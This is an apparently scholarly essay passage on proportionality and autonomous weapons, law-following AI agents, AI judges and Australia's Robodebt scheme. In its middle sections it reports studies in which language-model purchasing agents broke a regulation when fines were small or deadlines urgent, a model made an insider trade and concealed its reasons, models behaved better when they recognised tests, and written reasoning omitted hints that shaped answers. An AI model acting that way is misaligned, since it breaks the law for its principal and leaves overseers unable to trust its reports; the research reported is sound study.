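The proportionality test does not specify how much civilian harm is too much. In 2000 a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor proposed that the "reasonable military commander" should decide the relative values of military advantage and civilian harm. It said that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh civilian injuries differently, and that commanders from different armies would not always agree in close cases. It thought they would agree in many clear cases, and the football match is surely one of them.

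In 2020 the Israeli philosopher Daniel Statman and his colleagues published an experiment in which military officers and academic experts differed widely on how many civilian deaths various attacks could justify. Courts have also decided few cases on proportionality, so a program that tried to learn the limit from their judgments would have even less data than one learning "danger" from Dutch traffic cases.

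### Does assigning numbers help?

An army could end the uncertainty by fixing an exchange rate. Let *D* be the expected civilian deaths, *A* the expected gain in hours, and *k* the number of deaths the army will accept for each hour. An attack is then excessive if

*D* > *k* × *A*.

For the launcher, *D* is 3 and *A* is 4.8:

| Deaths accepted per hour gained (*k*) | Most deaths allowed | Is the strike excessive? |
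|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | Yes |
| 1 | 4.8 | No |

A machine can now compute the answer, but the answer depends on *k*, and no measurement of the street, the bakery or the missile would show what *k* should be. The formula also treats three almost certain deaths the same as a one per cent chance of killing 300 people, though a commander might reasonably order the first strike and refuse the second.

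The American military has used a simpler kind of number. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon, said that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike on a leader such as Saddam Hussein needed approval from the defence secretary or the president if it was expected to kill 30 or more civilians. The threshold determined who had to approve a strike, and 29 deaths could still be excessive. It also covered only the expected civilian deaths and not the military advantage they had to be weighed against. Human Rights Watch found that none of the 50 acknowledged strikes on Iraqi leaders in that campaign killed its target, so planners could realistically expect much less advantage from a strike than the value of killing a leader.

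Such limits can also change quickly, even when the law on proportionality does not. According to a New York Times investigation in December 2024, an Israeli order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike on a wide range of targets, whereas in earlier wars with Hamas the limit had rarely reached 10.

As with the braking figures in a car's safe distance, writing down a limit of 20 civilian deaths lets lawyers dispute it and investigators ask who set it. But armies usually keep such limits secret, and a number in a weapon's software can look like a technical setting when it is a decision about how many civilians may die.

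### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design for a law-abiding weapon is now a historical proposal. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin described an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It would sit between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon itself, and would work roughly like this:

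1. The program turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is a rocket launcher" or "there is a cemetery within 100 metres".
2. It checks the proposed attack against a list of prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the army's rules of engagement, which are its own orders on when to use force. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether the mission's orders positively require an attack on this target. If they do not, the robot holds its fire.
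4. It estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and firing position, and looks for a combination that would destroy the target with acceptable harm. The more important the target, the more harm it accepts.
5. If it finds no such combination, the robot does not fire.

Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor in a simulation based partly on an incident in Afghanistan in 2006, when American forces saw a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral but did not attack because the fighters were in a cemetery. The simulated aircraft also held its fire. An operator could overrule the governor but had to take responsibility for doing so.

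Arkin argued that robots might break the law less often than soldiers do, and that this would be reason enough to build them even if they were not perfect. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. Troops who reported high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have mistreated civilians.

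A robot need not be angry or afraid. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching fast has to decide whether to shoot before it reaches him, and some soldiers have killed families who had not understood the signal to stop. An army could let a robot wait until the car attacked, since it would lose only a machine. For checkpoints, this is a good argument for robots that take risks to avoid shooting, but an army could get much of the same benefit from a remotely controlled robot, whose operator is also out of danger.

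### How much of the law fits into the governor

The governor's second step is plausible for a rule like the one about cemeteries, which needs only a map and a distance. The fourth step involves proportionality, so someone has to specify how important each target is and how much harm that importance justifies. The governor would apply the commander's values consistently, but the commander would have to provide them. Morignot and Nashashibi's program had the same weakness, since it took the driver's patience as an input.

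Another objection is that the laws of war are much harder to follow than they look, because they are abstract and layered. Article 57 requires attackers to take "constant care" to spare civilians, but does not specify any actions. National manuals sit below the treaty, followed by rules of engagement and then the orders for a particular mission. Each layer may be stricter than the one above it but not looser. For example, the ban on attacking the cemetery came from rules of engagement, since the protocol does not forbid every attack on fighters in a cemetery. A soldier has to combine these layers, notice when the same word means different things in two of them, and recognise when a superior had no power to give an order. Almost any fact could also be relevant, such as the date of a local festival. People do much of this without noticing, so they underestimate how much a programmer would have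 to write down.

This shows that the task is difficult, not that it is impossible, and soldiers also get it wrong. The philosopher MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, goes further than Arkin and argues that the rule of law requires people to automate the law, including the law of war, as far as they can. Under the rule of law, impartial principles should govern, but the people who apply them are biased, tired and weak-willed. Programmers would have failings too, but they could work without the pressure of battle and have colleagues check for mistakes.

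He adds that no single robot would have to master all of morality. Human institutions already divide the work, with police officers making arrests and judges deciding guilt, and people accept that both sometimes make mistakes. He also imagines a country that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears that its allies would use any weapons it sent for revenge. The country could instead send autonomous weapons that it had programmed itself.

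The civil war example is persuasive only if the outside country is more impartial than its allies, and that country still has to choose how many civilian deaths to accept. Programming at leisure also has a drawback, because someone who writes the program before the attack doesn't know about the bakery.

MacIntosh distinguishes a "rote" conception of law, as the literal application of clear rules, from a "deliberation" conception, as a continuing argument about what ambiguous rules mean and where they apply. He accepts that the first is easier to automate, and he gives parking enforcement and income tax as examples of what a machine could do even on the second. A ban on firing within 100 metres of a cemetery resembles those examples, but proportionality is more like the standard of "reasonable care".

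He also observes that perceptual skills, such as recognising signs of pain, are the hardest to automate. Distinction depends on these skills. Machines have become much better at them since 2016, but people outside the armed forces can't easily test whether autonomous weapons now make fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers do. Anews notes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in an attack, so outsiders often can't tell which attacks to count.

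### What governments have agreed

Governments accept that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2023) found that they did not fully agree on how it applies.

The main American policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve most new kinds before development and again before use. Exceptions to the approval requirement include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. It also does not define "appropriate", so Pentagon officials have to apply the requirement as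 a standard.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict or explain, and all those that target people. It would confine the rest to places without civilians, limit how long and how widely they operate, and require effective supervision. In its working paper of August 2026, the ICRC also proposed allowing them to attack only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships. This would replace a hard judgement with a category that a sensor has a fair chance of recognising. Like any rule, it would be over-inclusive, since an autonomous weapon could never attack a bus, even one full of soldiers. It also would not settle whether attacking a tank parked outside a hospital is proportionate, which is presumably why the ICRC wants the ban on operating near civilians as well.

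Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. Their expert group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report by consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries backed the text.

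The group's Dutch chair presented the report at a preparatory meeting a week later. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report characterises the weapons, affirms that the law of war applies, and requires human judgement and control. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions and changes at the last minute. Russia's delegate welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new prohibitions, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of control. Another United Nations transcript records that Türkiye had earlier said it understood that the agreed elements would create no new legal obligations.

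The convention's Review Conference then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating a set of rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The United States instead proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines, as Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) reports. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop".

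The experts now have two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee a month earlier.

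In the meantime, the existing rules apply. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state that has joined the protocol to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and does not have to publish the result.

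## Whether obeying the law is enough for a machine

Some lawyers and philosophers think engineers should try to build machines that never break the law, rather than machines that follow a moral theory. Critics answer that a machine that always obeyed the law could still do a great deal of harm, and in most of the common-law world it could leave a stranger to drown.

### Why law and not a moral theory

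A kitchen robot might refuse to cook meat because its maker believes killing animals for food is wrong. The company may have a good philosophical argument, but its customers will ask who gave it the right to decide. Legislators have settled the question for now by letting people eat meat. Anyone who disagrees can campaign and vote to change the law, but nobody outside the company has a say in how the robot is designed.

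In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) make this argument about AI systems in general. Companies now write the principles that their systems follow with little public involvement, whereas democratic lawmaking is supposed to be open and accountable. Law is also more detailed than a company's list of principles, because courts have tested it in real disputes, and it includes methods for resolving conflicts between its own rules. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that AI could threaten the law's legitimacy if it comes to draft statutes and decide cases, because AI systems could then end up writing the rules that govern them.

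The philosopher Ava Thomas Wright reaches a similar conclusion from Kant, who separated duties of right from duties of virtue. Other people may force us to perform duties of right, such as not assaulting anyone, but not duties of virtue, such as being generous. Wright argues that in a society of equals, only public institutions to which everyone could consent, not individuals or companies, have the authority to settle moral disputes for everyone. Wright concludes that engineers should build "rightful machines", which respect duties of right, before they try to build virtuous ones.

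This approach gives a clear answer to some moral dilemmas. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a machine beside the track could divert it towards one. If the machine has a duty of right not to kill the one, and only a duty of virtue to save the five, it should not divert the trolley. Most people in surveys say they would divert it, so some will think a clear answer doesn't justify four more deaths.

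Bryan Casey, an American legal scholar, argued in his 2017 article "Amoral Machines" that companies will design their machines to suit the law, regardless of what philosophers recommend. He built on Holmes's 1897 advice that anyone who wants to know the law should look at it as a "bad man" does, caring only about what will happen to him if he breaks it. Casey expects the makers of driverless cars to behave like the bad man and keep their expected legal costs low. If the public dislikes the cars that result, legislators should change what the companies have to pay for.

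Casey is probably right about what motivates most companies, and his advice to legislators is useful. But a car designed only to limit liability would reproduce the law's distortions, such as damages that can be higher for killing a banker than for killing a pensioner. Nothing in that design would make the car obey a law that nobody enforced, either.

### Loyal agents that refuse illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want machines that do not behave like the bad man. They focus on AI agents that can do anything an expert can do at a computer. This excludes most robots, although such an agent might fly a military drone remotely.

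A law-following AI works loyally for its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, but refuses to do anything illegal on the principal's behalf. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when this serves its principal. If a minister ordered an unlawful search of a journalist's tax records, a law-following agent would refuse, whereas a henchman would consider whether anyone was likely to notice before deciding whether to comply.

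O'Keefe and colleagues consider the case for law-following AI strongest in government. Someone who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems that obeyed illegal orders replaced them, nobody would be left to refuse. Human officials also have to worry about going to prison, but that threat would not deter a program.

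O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs such as negligence. They are unsure which other laws to include, and their proposal does not require perfect obedience to every law. They might also let an agent take an action that could turn out to be illegal. Some such allowance seems necessary, since lawyers often disagree about what is lawful, and an agent that refused whenever there was any doubt would get little done. But doubt about whether an act is legal is different from doubt about whether anyone will find out, and an agent that counted the second in the act's favour would be behaving like a henchman.

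The law currently imposes duties on the people and companies behind an agent, not on the agent itself. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making the agent a "legal actor". The law would treat some actions as the agent's own and impose duties on it, without giving it rights or making it a legal person. Its developers and users would still have duties.

One objection to giving AI systems legal duties is that software is only a tool. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require that it do so. They also acknowledge that slavery is an ugly precedent for duties without rights, and they leave open whether some AI systems might one day deserve legal protection.

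Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, offers more useful precedents. A Spanish investment fund is not a legal person, but it has its own tax number and assets, and people can sue it. Legislators could treat an AI agent similarly, with money set aside for fines and damages. They could also let a regulator withdraw the agent's licence if it kept trying to break the law. Hernandez Delgado thinks the legal part of the proposal is feasible and that the hard part is making the agent obey.

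### Checking that an agent complies

O'Keefe and colleagues would punish lawbreaking after it happens, but in high-stakes settings such as government they would also require proof that an agent follows the law before it is deployed. Kolt and colleagues add independent monitoring after deployment, certification for high-risk uses, and a system for reporting incidents.

The tests have to measure conduct as well as knowledge. An agent could explain copyright law correctly and still put other people's photographs on a website without permission. According to *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), existing benchmarks do not systematically examine whether agents obey legal constraints while doing real tasks. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) examines what the agent does during the task, because looking only at the finished work would miss unlawful omissions, such as failing to check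 that a customer has consented. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents break European Union law while carrying out harmless requests, but it does not cover tasks that take several steps.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company, where each had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. In one version, the legal department said in a note that a state environmental regulation "now requires" certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but had no certificate, while the cheapest certified one charged $5,200 and took five days longer to deliver. The researchers made each request 25 times.

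When the note gave only this order, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Obeying the regulation also cost $2,400, so if the chance of being fined were one in ten, a company would save $2,160 on average by breaking it. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed only 34 per cent of the time under these conditions. When the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely, it went back to obeying every time, much as the bad man would.

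Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres that introduced a fine for late collection. Parents then collected their children late more often, apparently because they treated the fine as a price.

A deadline had an even larger effect. When the user said the purchase was urgent and enforcement was weak, no model obeyed the law more than 9 per cent of the time, and ten never did. The researchers then told the models to follow all applicable laws whatever the user requested. This helped most models, but only one returned to full compliance. The table shows seven of the twelve models.

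| Model | Ordered to comply | Ordered to comply, small and unlikely fine | Urgent purchase, small and unlikely fine, told to follow all laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 45% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 0% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 8% |

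The deadline results are weaker evidence of lawbreaking than they look. In those runs, the note stated neutrally that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, but did not directly order the model to comply. The models' overall compliance rates, from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent, also include runs in which the note said that using certified suppliers was not mandatory, and a model that picked the cheaper supplier in those runs hardly broke the law. Gemini's 34 per cent is harder to excuse, because the order was plain. Still, this was a simulated purchase of toner, and ten of the models were ones that companies can download and run themselves, so the strongest commercial models might do better.

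The models rarely hid their violations. In 96 per cent of about 6,700 cases, the model mentioned the regulation in its reply, so an attentive manager could have caught the violation. Many models also corrected themselves when simply asked to double-check.

Hernandez Delgado worries more about agents that hide their lawbreaking. In an older experiment that Okamoto and colleagues describe, GPT-4 acted as a trader under pressure from its manager, made an illegal insider trade, and then concealed its reasons. Other experiments suggest that capable models can recognise a test and behave better during it. An agent might therefore pass a certification exam and break the law afterwards, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". The proposed remedies include continued monitoring and limits on what the agent can do.

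O'Keefe and colleagues accept that no current training method guarantees obedience to any set of constraints. This weakens one argument for choosing law over ethics, that law is easier to build into a machine. Hernandez Delgado objects that O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason to expect better results with law than with moral values. A legal code may be a clearer target, but engineers would still have to use the same unreliable methods to train a machine to follow it.

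### Omissions, loopholes and unjust laws

Even a machine that reliably obeyed the law might do wrong. In most American states, a delivery robot could legally roll past a man who had collapsed on the pavement. Kolt and colleagues respond that the law is a "lower bound" for AI systems, so obeying it is necessary but not sufficient. A manufacturer can add other requirements, such as calling an ambulance.

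That is a good answer for omissions, because calling an ambulance is also lawful. Someone at the company still has to choose the additional requirements, which raises the question of legitimacy again on a smaller scale. Few customers would object to a robot that calls an ambulance, but many would object to one that refuses to cook meat.

Loopholes are harder to deal with. British workers are generally entitled to a twenty-minute break if they work more than six hours in a day. Suppose a supermarket tells an agent to cut staff costs within the law, and the agent gives everyone shifts of five hours and fifty-nine minutes. This obeys the law but defeats its purpose. Human managers can do the same, and Kolt and colleagues note that lawyers exploit loopholes for their clients, but an agent could search every statute for such gaps and use them in thousands of shops at once. Legislators could use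 similar agents to find loopholes first and close them, but amending a law would probably take longer than changing the supermarket's rota.

Kolt and colleagues suggest designing agents to obey the spirit of the law as well as its letter. An agent might treat the law as people do when they take what Hart called the "internal point of view", accepting a rule as a standard for their own conduct and not merely as a warning about penalties. O'Keefe and colleagues also contrast this attitude with the bad man's. They think engineers could design an agent to act as if it had this attitude, whether or not it has any mental states.

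Hernandez Delgado replies that following the spirit of the law "collapses back into value alignment", the attempt to give machines good values. An agent needs moral or social judgement to know what a law is for, and people will dispute that judgement just as they dispute ethics.

The objection is right about hard cases but seems too strong as a general claim. An agent does not need a complete theory of justice to work out that the law on breaks exists to let workers rest. Its makers would also be asking it to serve a purpose chosen by legislators rather than by the company. But when a law has several purposes, or the legislators disagreed about them, the agent would have to make a moral choice, and the company that trained it would influence that choice.

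Treating the law as a lower bound fails when the law requires something wrong. A manufacturer can add duties where the law is silent, but it cannot add a kindness that the law forbids and still obey the law. The Fugitive Slave Act even commanded "all good citizens" to help capture escaped slaves when called on, so a machine could not have obeyed it while declining to take part.

Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned system must clearly refuse to comply with laws that support slavery or genocide. This is surely correct, but it means that obedience is not strictly a minimum standard, since the right conduct sometimes requires breaking the law. They also warn that machines which choose the laws they follow could undermine the rule of law. They suggest, among other things, using international human rights as a check on domestic law. That would deal with slavery, but it would help less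 with their other example, a tax law that mainly hurts a minority too small or weak to change it by voting. Wright's approach would similarly rule out a slave law, because such a law could not come from institutions to which everyone could consent. In either case somebody has to decide in advance which laws fail the test, and for a commercial machine that would probably be the manufacturer.

### Laws written with people in mind

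Some conduct is lawful because people can't do enough of it to cause much harm. A person who books tables at three restaurants and cancels two at the last minute is rude but does limited damage. If ten million agents did this every evening for their users, many restaurants would have half their tables empty. Kolt and colleagues give the more serious example of large numbers of agents learning to get around rules against manipulating financial markets. Legislators can change the law, but they usually act after the damage has begun, and an agent built only to obey existing law would carry on until they did.

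Legislators also write many laws expecting only partial enforcement. Kolt and colleagues mention a driverless car that obeys every speed limit even in a medical emergency, when most people would want it to go faster. O'Keefe and colleagues can reply that they never asked for perfect obedience. But the exception must depend on the emergency. If engineers let the car speed wherever the police seldom check, it will act like the bad man, who obeys the law only to avoid punishment.

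Many crimes depend on what someone knew or intended. Fraud, for example, generally requires more than an honest mistake, and critics doubt that a program can intend anything. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts cannot observe human intentions directly either, and infer them from outward evidence. If an agent reads a test report showing that a pill does not work and then writes an advertisement saying that it does, a court could use the agent's records to treat the claim as deliberate without deciding whether the agent is conscious. Courts already attribute intentions to companies in a similar way. This answer works as long as the records show what produced the advertisement, but a language model's stated reasons may not reveal this.

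An agent also has to know which country's law applies. A car can mostly follow the law of the place where it is driving. But a user in Germany might ask an agent built by a Californian company and running on servers in Ireland to write to someone in Brazil. Kolt and colleagues note that lawyers already have rules for choosing between legal systems, and suggest giving agents location data and up-to-date collections of each country's laws.

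An agent might also follow whichever law is strictest. This works when one country permits what another forbids, but not when one requires what another forbids. An American court may order a company to hand over emails that European data protection law forbids it to send. Companies in that position hire lawyers and negotiate, and an agent should probably stop and refer the matter to them.

### What the developers have chosen

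OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and they give law different roles. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly requires models to comply with applicable law. In the versions from late 2025, this covers illegal actions that a model takes as an agent as well as illegal content. The Model Spec also ranks instructions in a "chain of command", so that a user cannot override the requirement. But OpenAI does not want its models to enforce law or morality on their own initiative. A model that finds evidence of fraud in a company's accounts should refuse to help with the fraud, but should not decide by itself to report it to the authorities.

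Anthropic's first constitution for its Claude models, published in 2023, borrowed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and from Apple's terms of service. Kolt and colleagues note that the revised version, published in January 2026, no longer does this. It relies mainly on the model's judgement and a few absolute prohibitions, and the rule of law is one of many considerations that Claude should weigh. Anthropic also writes that conscience and basic decency should serve as a backstop where the letter of the law would allow something morally catastrophic, or where the law deteriorates.

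Anthropic uses much the same argument about dictators as O'Keefe and colleagues. Seizing power has traditionally required many people's cooperation, so Claude should refuse to help, as a soldier or official might, even if Anthropic asks. O'Keefe and colleagues want the agent to refuse because the order is illegal, whereas Anthropic wants Claude to refuse even if the law changes, which would matter if the dictator controlled the legislature. The drawback is that the model is then guided by a private company's view of legitimate power, which voters did not choose.

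Neither document shows how a model will behave under pressure. Okamoto and colleagues found that developers' descriptions of their training methods did not predict which models obeyed the regulation, so a company that wants a lawful purchasing agent would have to test it first.

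## Whether a person must decide when lives are at stake

A machine could pass every test of lawfulness, and people might still object to letting it decide whether someone dies. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, put this objection to governments in 2013. He was writing about weapons, and thought that a person should take the decision to kill and accept responsibility for each life lost. A general version, which would also cover judges and cars, runs roughly like this:

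1. Anyone who decides to inflict grave harm on a person owes that person a justification.
2. The justification has to give the reasons that actually led to the decision. Reasons that someone makes up afterwards do not count.
3. Somebody must be answerable for the decision, and must have been free to show mercy.
4. A machine has no such reasons, cannot answer for what it does and cannot show mercy.
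5. People should therefore not delegate these decisions to machines.

The duty to justify harm clearly applies to a judge who sends a named defendant to prison, or an operator who picks out a man on a screen. It applies less neatly to a driverless car. Engineers who assume that the car in front will never brake harder than 8 m/s² expose everyone nearby to a small risk, but they have not decided to hurt anyone in particular. They still owe people a justification, which they can give in advance and in general terms, for example that cars with this setting injure fewer people than human drivers do. A defendant would rightly reject a general answer, such as that the court is usually right, because he wants to know why he in particular is going to prison.

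### Reasons and rationalisations

University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Eric Posner set out three obstacles to replacing judges with AI. A model can write plausible legal reasons, but it is unclear whether it decided for those reasons. Judges also work within a hierarchy of courts and respond to political and social pressure, which engineers would find hard to reproduce. The third obstacle, which Posner calls the "paradox of the official story", is that judges' public justifications differ from how they actually reach decisions, so a model trained on legal texts may learn only the public version.

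There is some evidence for the first obstacle. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may disclose more of what influences their answers, but someone reading their reasoning can't easily tell whether they do.

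However, the third obstacle undermines the first as an argument for human judges. If judges' opinions don't record why they decide, then judges also fail to give the reasons that moved them. Ordinary people have the same trouble. In a Swedish experiment published in 2005, people chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most of the time they didn't notice, and many then explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected.

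Stated reasons can be useful even when they are rationalisations, because they commit the judge. If she refuses to enforce a promise for lack of consideration, she will have to explain herself if she enforces a similar one next month, and a higher court can overrule her if the reason is bad. A court could hold a model to its earlier opinions in the same way, provided the supplier did not replace the model in between. Requiring the decider to have acted on the stated reasons therefore seems too strict. A defendant mainly needs reasons that he can dispute and that the court will apply to other people too.

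Posner prefers human judges whether or not they are honest about their motives. In very close cases, he would like "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". A coin toss involves no legal reasons, so he evidently values having a person to argue with in such cases.

### A judge that only predicts

Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, gives a separate argument against AI judges that would apply even if they never made a mistake. He imagines a "syntax monster" that has studied the patterns of words in existing texts and can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. People put the monster in charge of a court, and it orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. Tom asks why. The judgment contains legal reasons because a human judge would have written some, but the monster actually based it on which patterns of words tend to follow others. Afrouzi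 thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and leave without paying.

Nobody would have this complaint if the monster replaced an economist who predicts the market, since a forecast only has to be accurate. A judgment must also rest on reasons of a kind that could justify it, even if those reasons turn out to be bad. Afrouzi argues that AI systems cannot meet this requirement because, however advanced they become, they work from correlations.

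Afrouzi argues mainly against Volokh, who would accept an AI judge whose opinions people find persuasive. Afrouzi replies that many disputes have no right answer until a court gives one, so the outcome is right partly because of how the court reached it. A persuasive opinion added afterwards cannot make up for a bad process. A human judge could fix this by considering every case afresh, but then the machine's decision would be redundant.

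One objection is that human reasoning also comes from physical processes in the brain, which have nothing to do with justice. Afrouzi answers that people give reasons at the level of conscious thought, not of neurons. He adds that if human reasoning also had nothing to do with justice, this would discredit human courts without justifying AI ones. He is more worried about juries, which give no reasons and whose members may vote the same way for different reasons. He sketches several replies, but admits that he may have to limit his argument to trials without a jury.

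The argument depends on the claim that AI can only work by correlation. Afrouzi limits this claim to systems that learn from data, so it doesn't apply to the British Nationality Act program, which based its conclusion that Peter was a citizen on its clauses. Even for language models, the claim needs more support than he gives it. A law student also learns from examples which arguments judges accept, and nobody concludes that she can only predict what judges will say. To show that a model is different, one would need evidence about how it reaches its answers as well as about its training.

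Afrouzi also rejects the argument that AI judges would help people who now wait years for a hearing. He blames the delays on underfunding, which he calls a political choice. That may be true, but it doesn't help people whose governments underfund the courts.

### Answerability and mercy

Chesterman (2022), in *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, puts more weight on authority than on motives. He accepts that a rational answer is enough for many legal questions, but thinks that for others the answer may matter less than how and why someone reached it, and whom the public can hold accountable for the consequences. One of his examples is a Chinese system that warns judges when a proposed decision departs significantly from past cases. The judge still signs the judgment, but may find it easier to follow the warning than to justify ignoring it.

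A machine cannot go to prison or feel ashamed, but people and institutions can still answer for what it does. Institutions can pay compensation and change their methods, and legislators can make individuals responsible for what they tell regulators. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information about driverless cars from regulators or to give them false information, and senior managers can be guilty too. These offences make someone answerable for concealing a known danger. They don't help much when everyone was careful and the car still killed someone, but human drivers who were careful don't go to prison for fatal crashes either.

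Mercy is harder to transfer to an institution. Unlike equity, which corrects a law that has gone wrong, mercy spares someone to whom the law rightly applies. George Orwell described having a chance, during the Spanish Civil War, to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not fire, partly because of the trousers. An engineer could program a weapon to spare a soldier in that situation, but only because Orwell had already thought of doing so.

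Even so, people routinely accept decisions that leave no room for mercy. A gunner firing at a position ten kilometres away can't see the people there well enough to spare any of them, and a mandatory sentence stops a judge from being lenient. People who are free to show mercy may also show it only to those they like. The possibility of mercy is a good reason to keep a person involved in punishing or targeting someone, but it has little to do with a car braking for a pedestrian, who has done nothing that calls for mercy.

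### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme tests the idea that institutions can answer for automated decisions. Before it began, officials chose about 20,000 suspicious benefit files a year to review. An officer read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for pay details. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 letters a week.

According to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the overview from the Royal Commission's report on the scheme, the letters told people to go online and explain any difference between the income they had declared and the income in their tax records. If they confirmed the figure from the tax records or didn't reply, the system calculated a debt by averaging that income over the period their employer had given, often the whole year.

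Deanna Amato worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and then claimed a student benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone like her earned $31,200 from July to December and nothing from January to June, and that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $400 a fortnight.

| January to June | Income per fortnight | Benefit lost per fortnight | Debt over 13 fortnights |
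|---|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| What averaging assumed | $1,200 | $400 | $5,200 |

The scheme also added a penalty of 10 per cent, so the government would have demanded $5,720 from someone who owed nothing.

This was unlawful because the Social Security Act based entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight, so that people received help when they needed it. A yearly average does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight unless their income was steady. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who analysed the data for the Commission, reports that among people on unemployment or student benefits who had any earnings, only about one in twenty had a stable income over the year.

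The department therefore had no proof of most of these debts, and left people to disprove them. People had to find payslips from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had advised keeping them for only six months. The debt notices did not show how the debts were calculated, and staff had left the compliance team's telephone number out of the first letters so that people would have to respond online. One woman's lawyers, in submissions published by Victoria Legal Aid, argued that the government was relying on "predictions and speculation" about her income. They said the department used its powers to ask her employer only after she had gone to court.

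BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the Commission also found at least three suicides connected with the scheme, and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". Rhys Cauzzo was 28 when he died in January 2017, while the government was pursuing him for debts. Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reports that the minister, Alan Tudge, wrote to Cauzzo's mother that the department had handled the case "appropriately, professionally and sensitively". The Commission found the letter misleading. It also found that by July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two suicides that families had linked to the scheme, but did not order a full review of it. Tudge denied being indifferent to the deaths.

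People had plenty of chances to stop the scheme. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. Tribunal members later cancelled individual debts because an average could not prove them, but the department corrected only those cases and continued the scheme. The government did not accept a declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt until November 2019, when Amato's case reached the Federal Court. It eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

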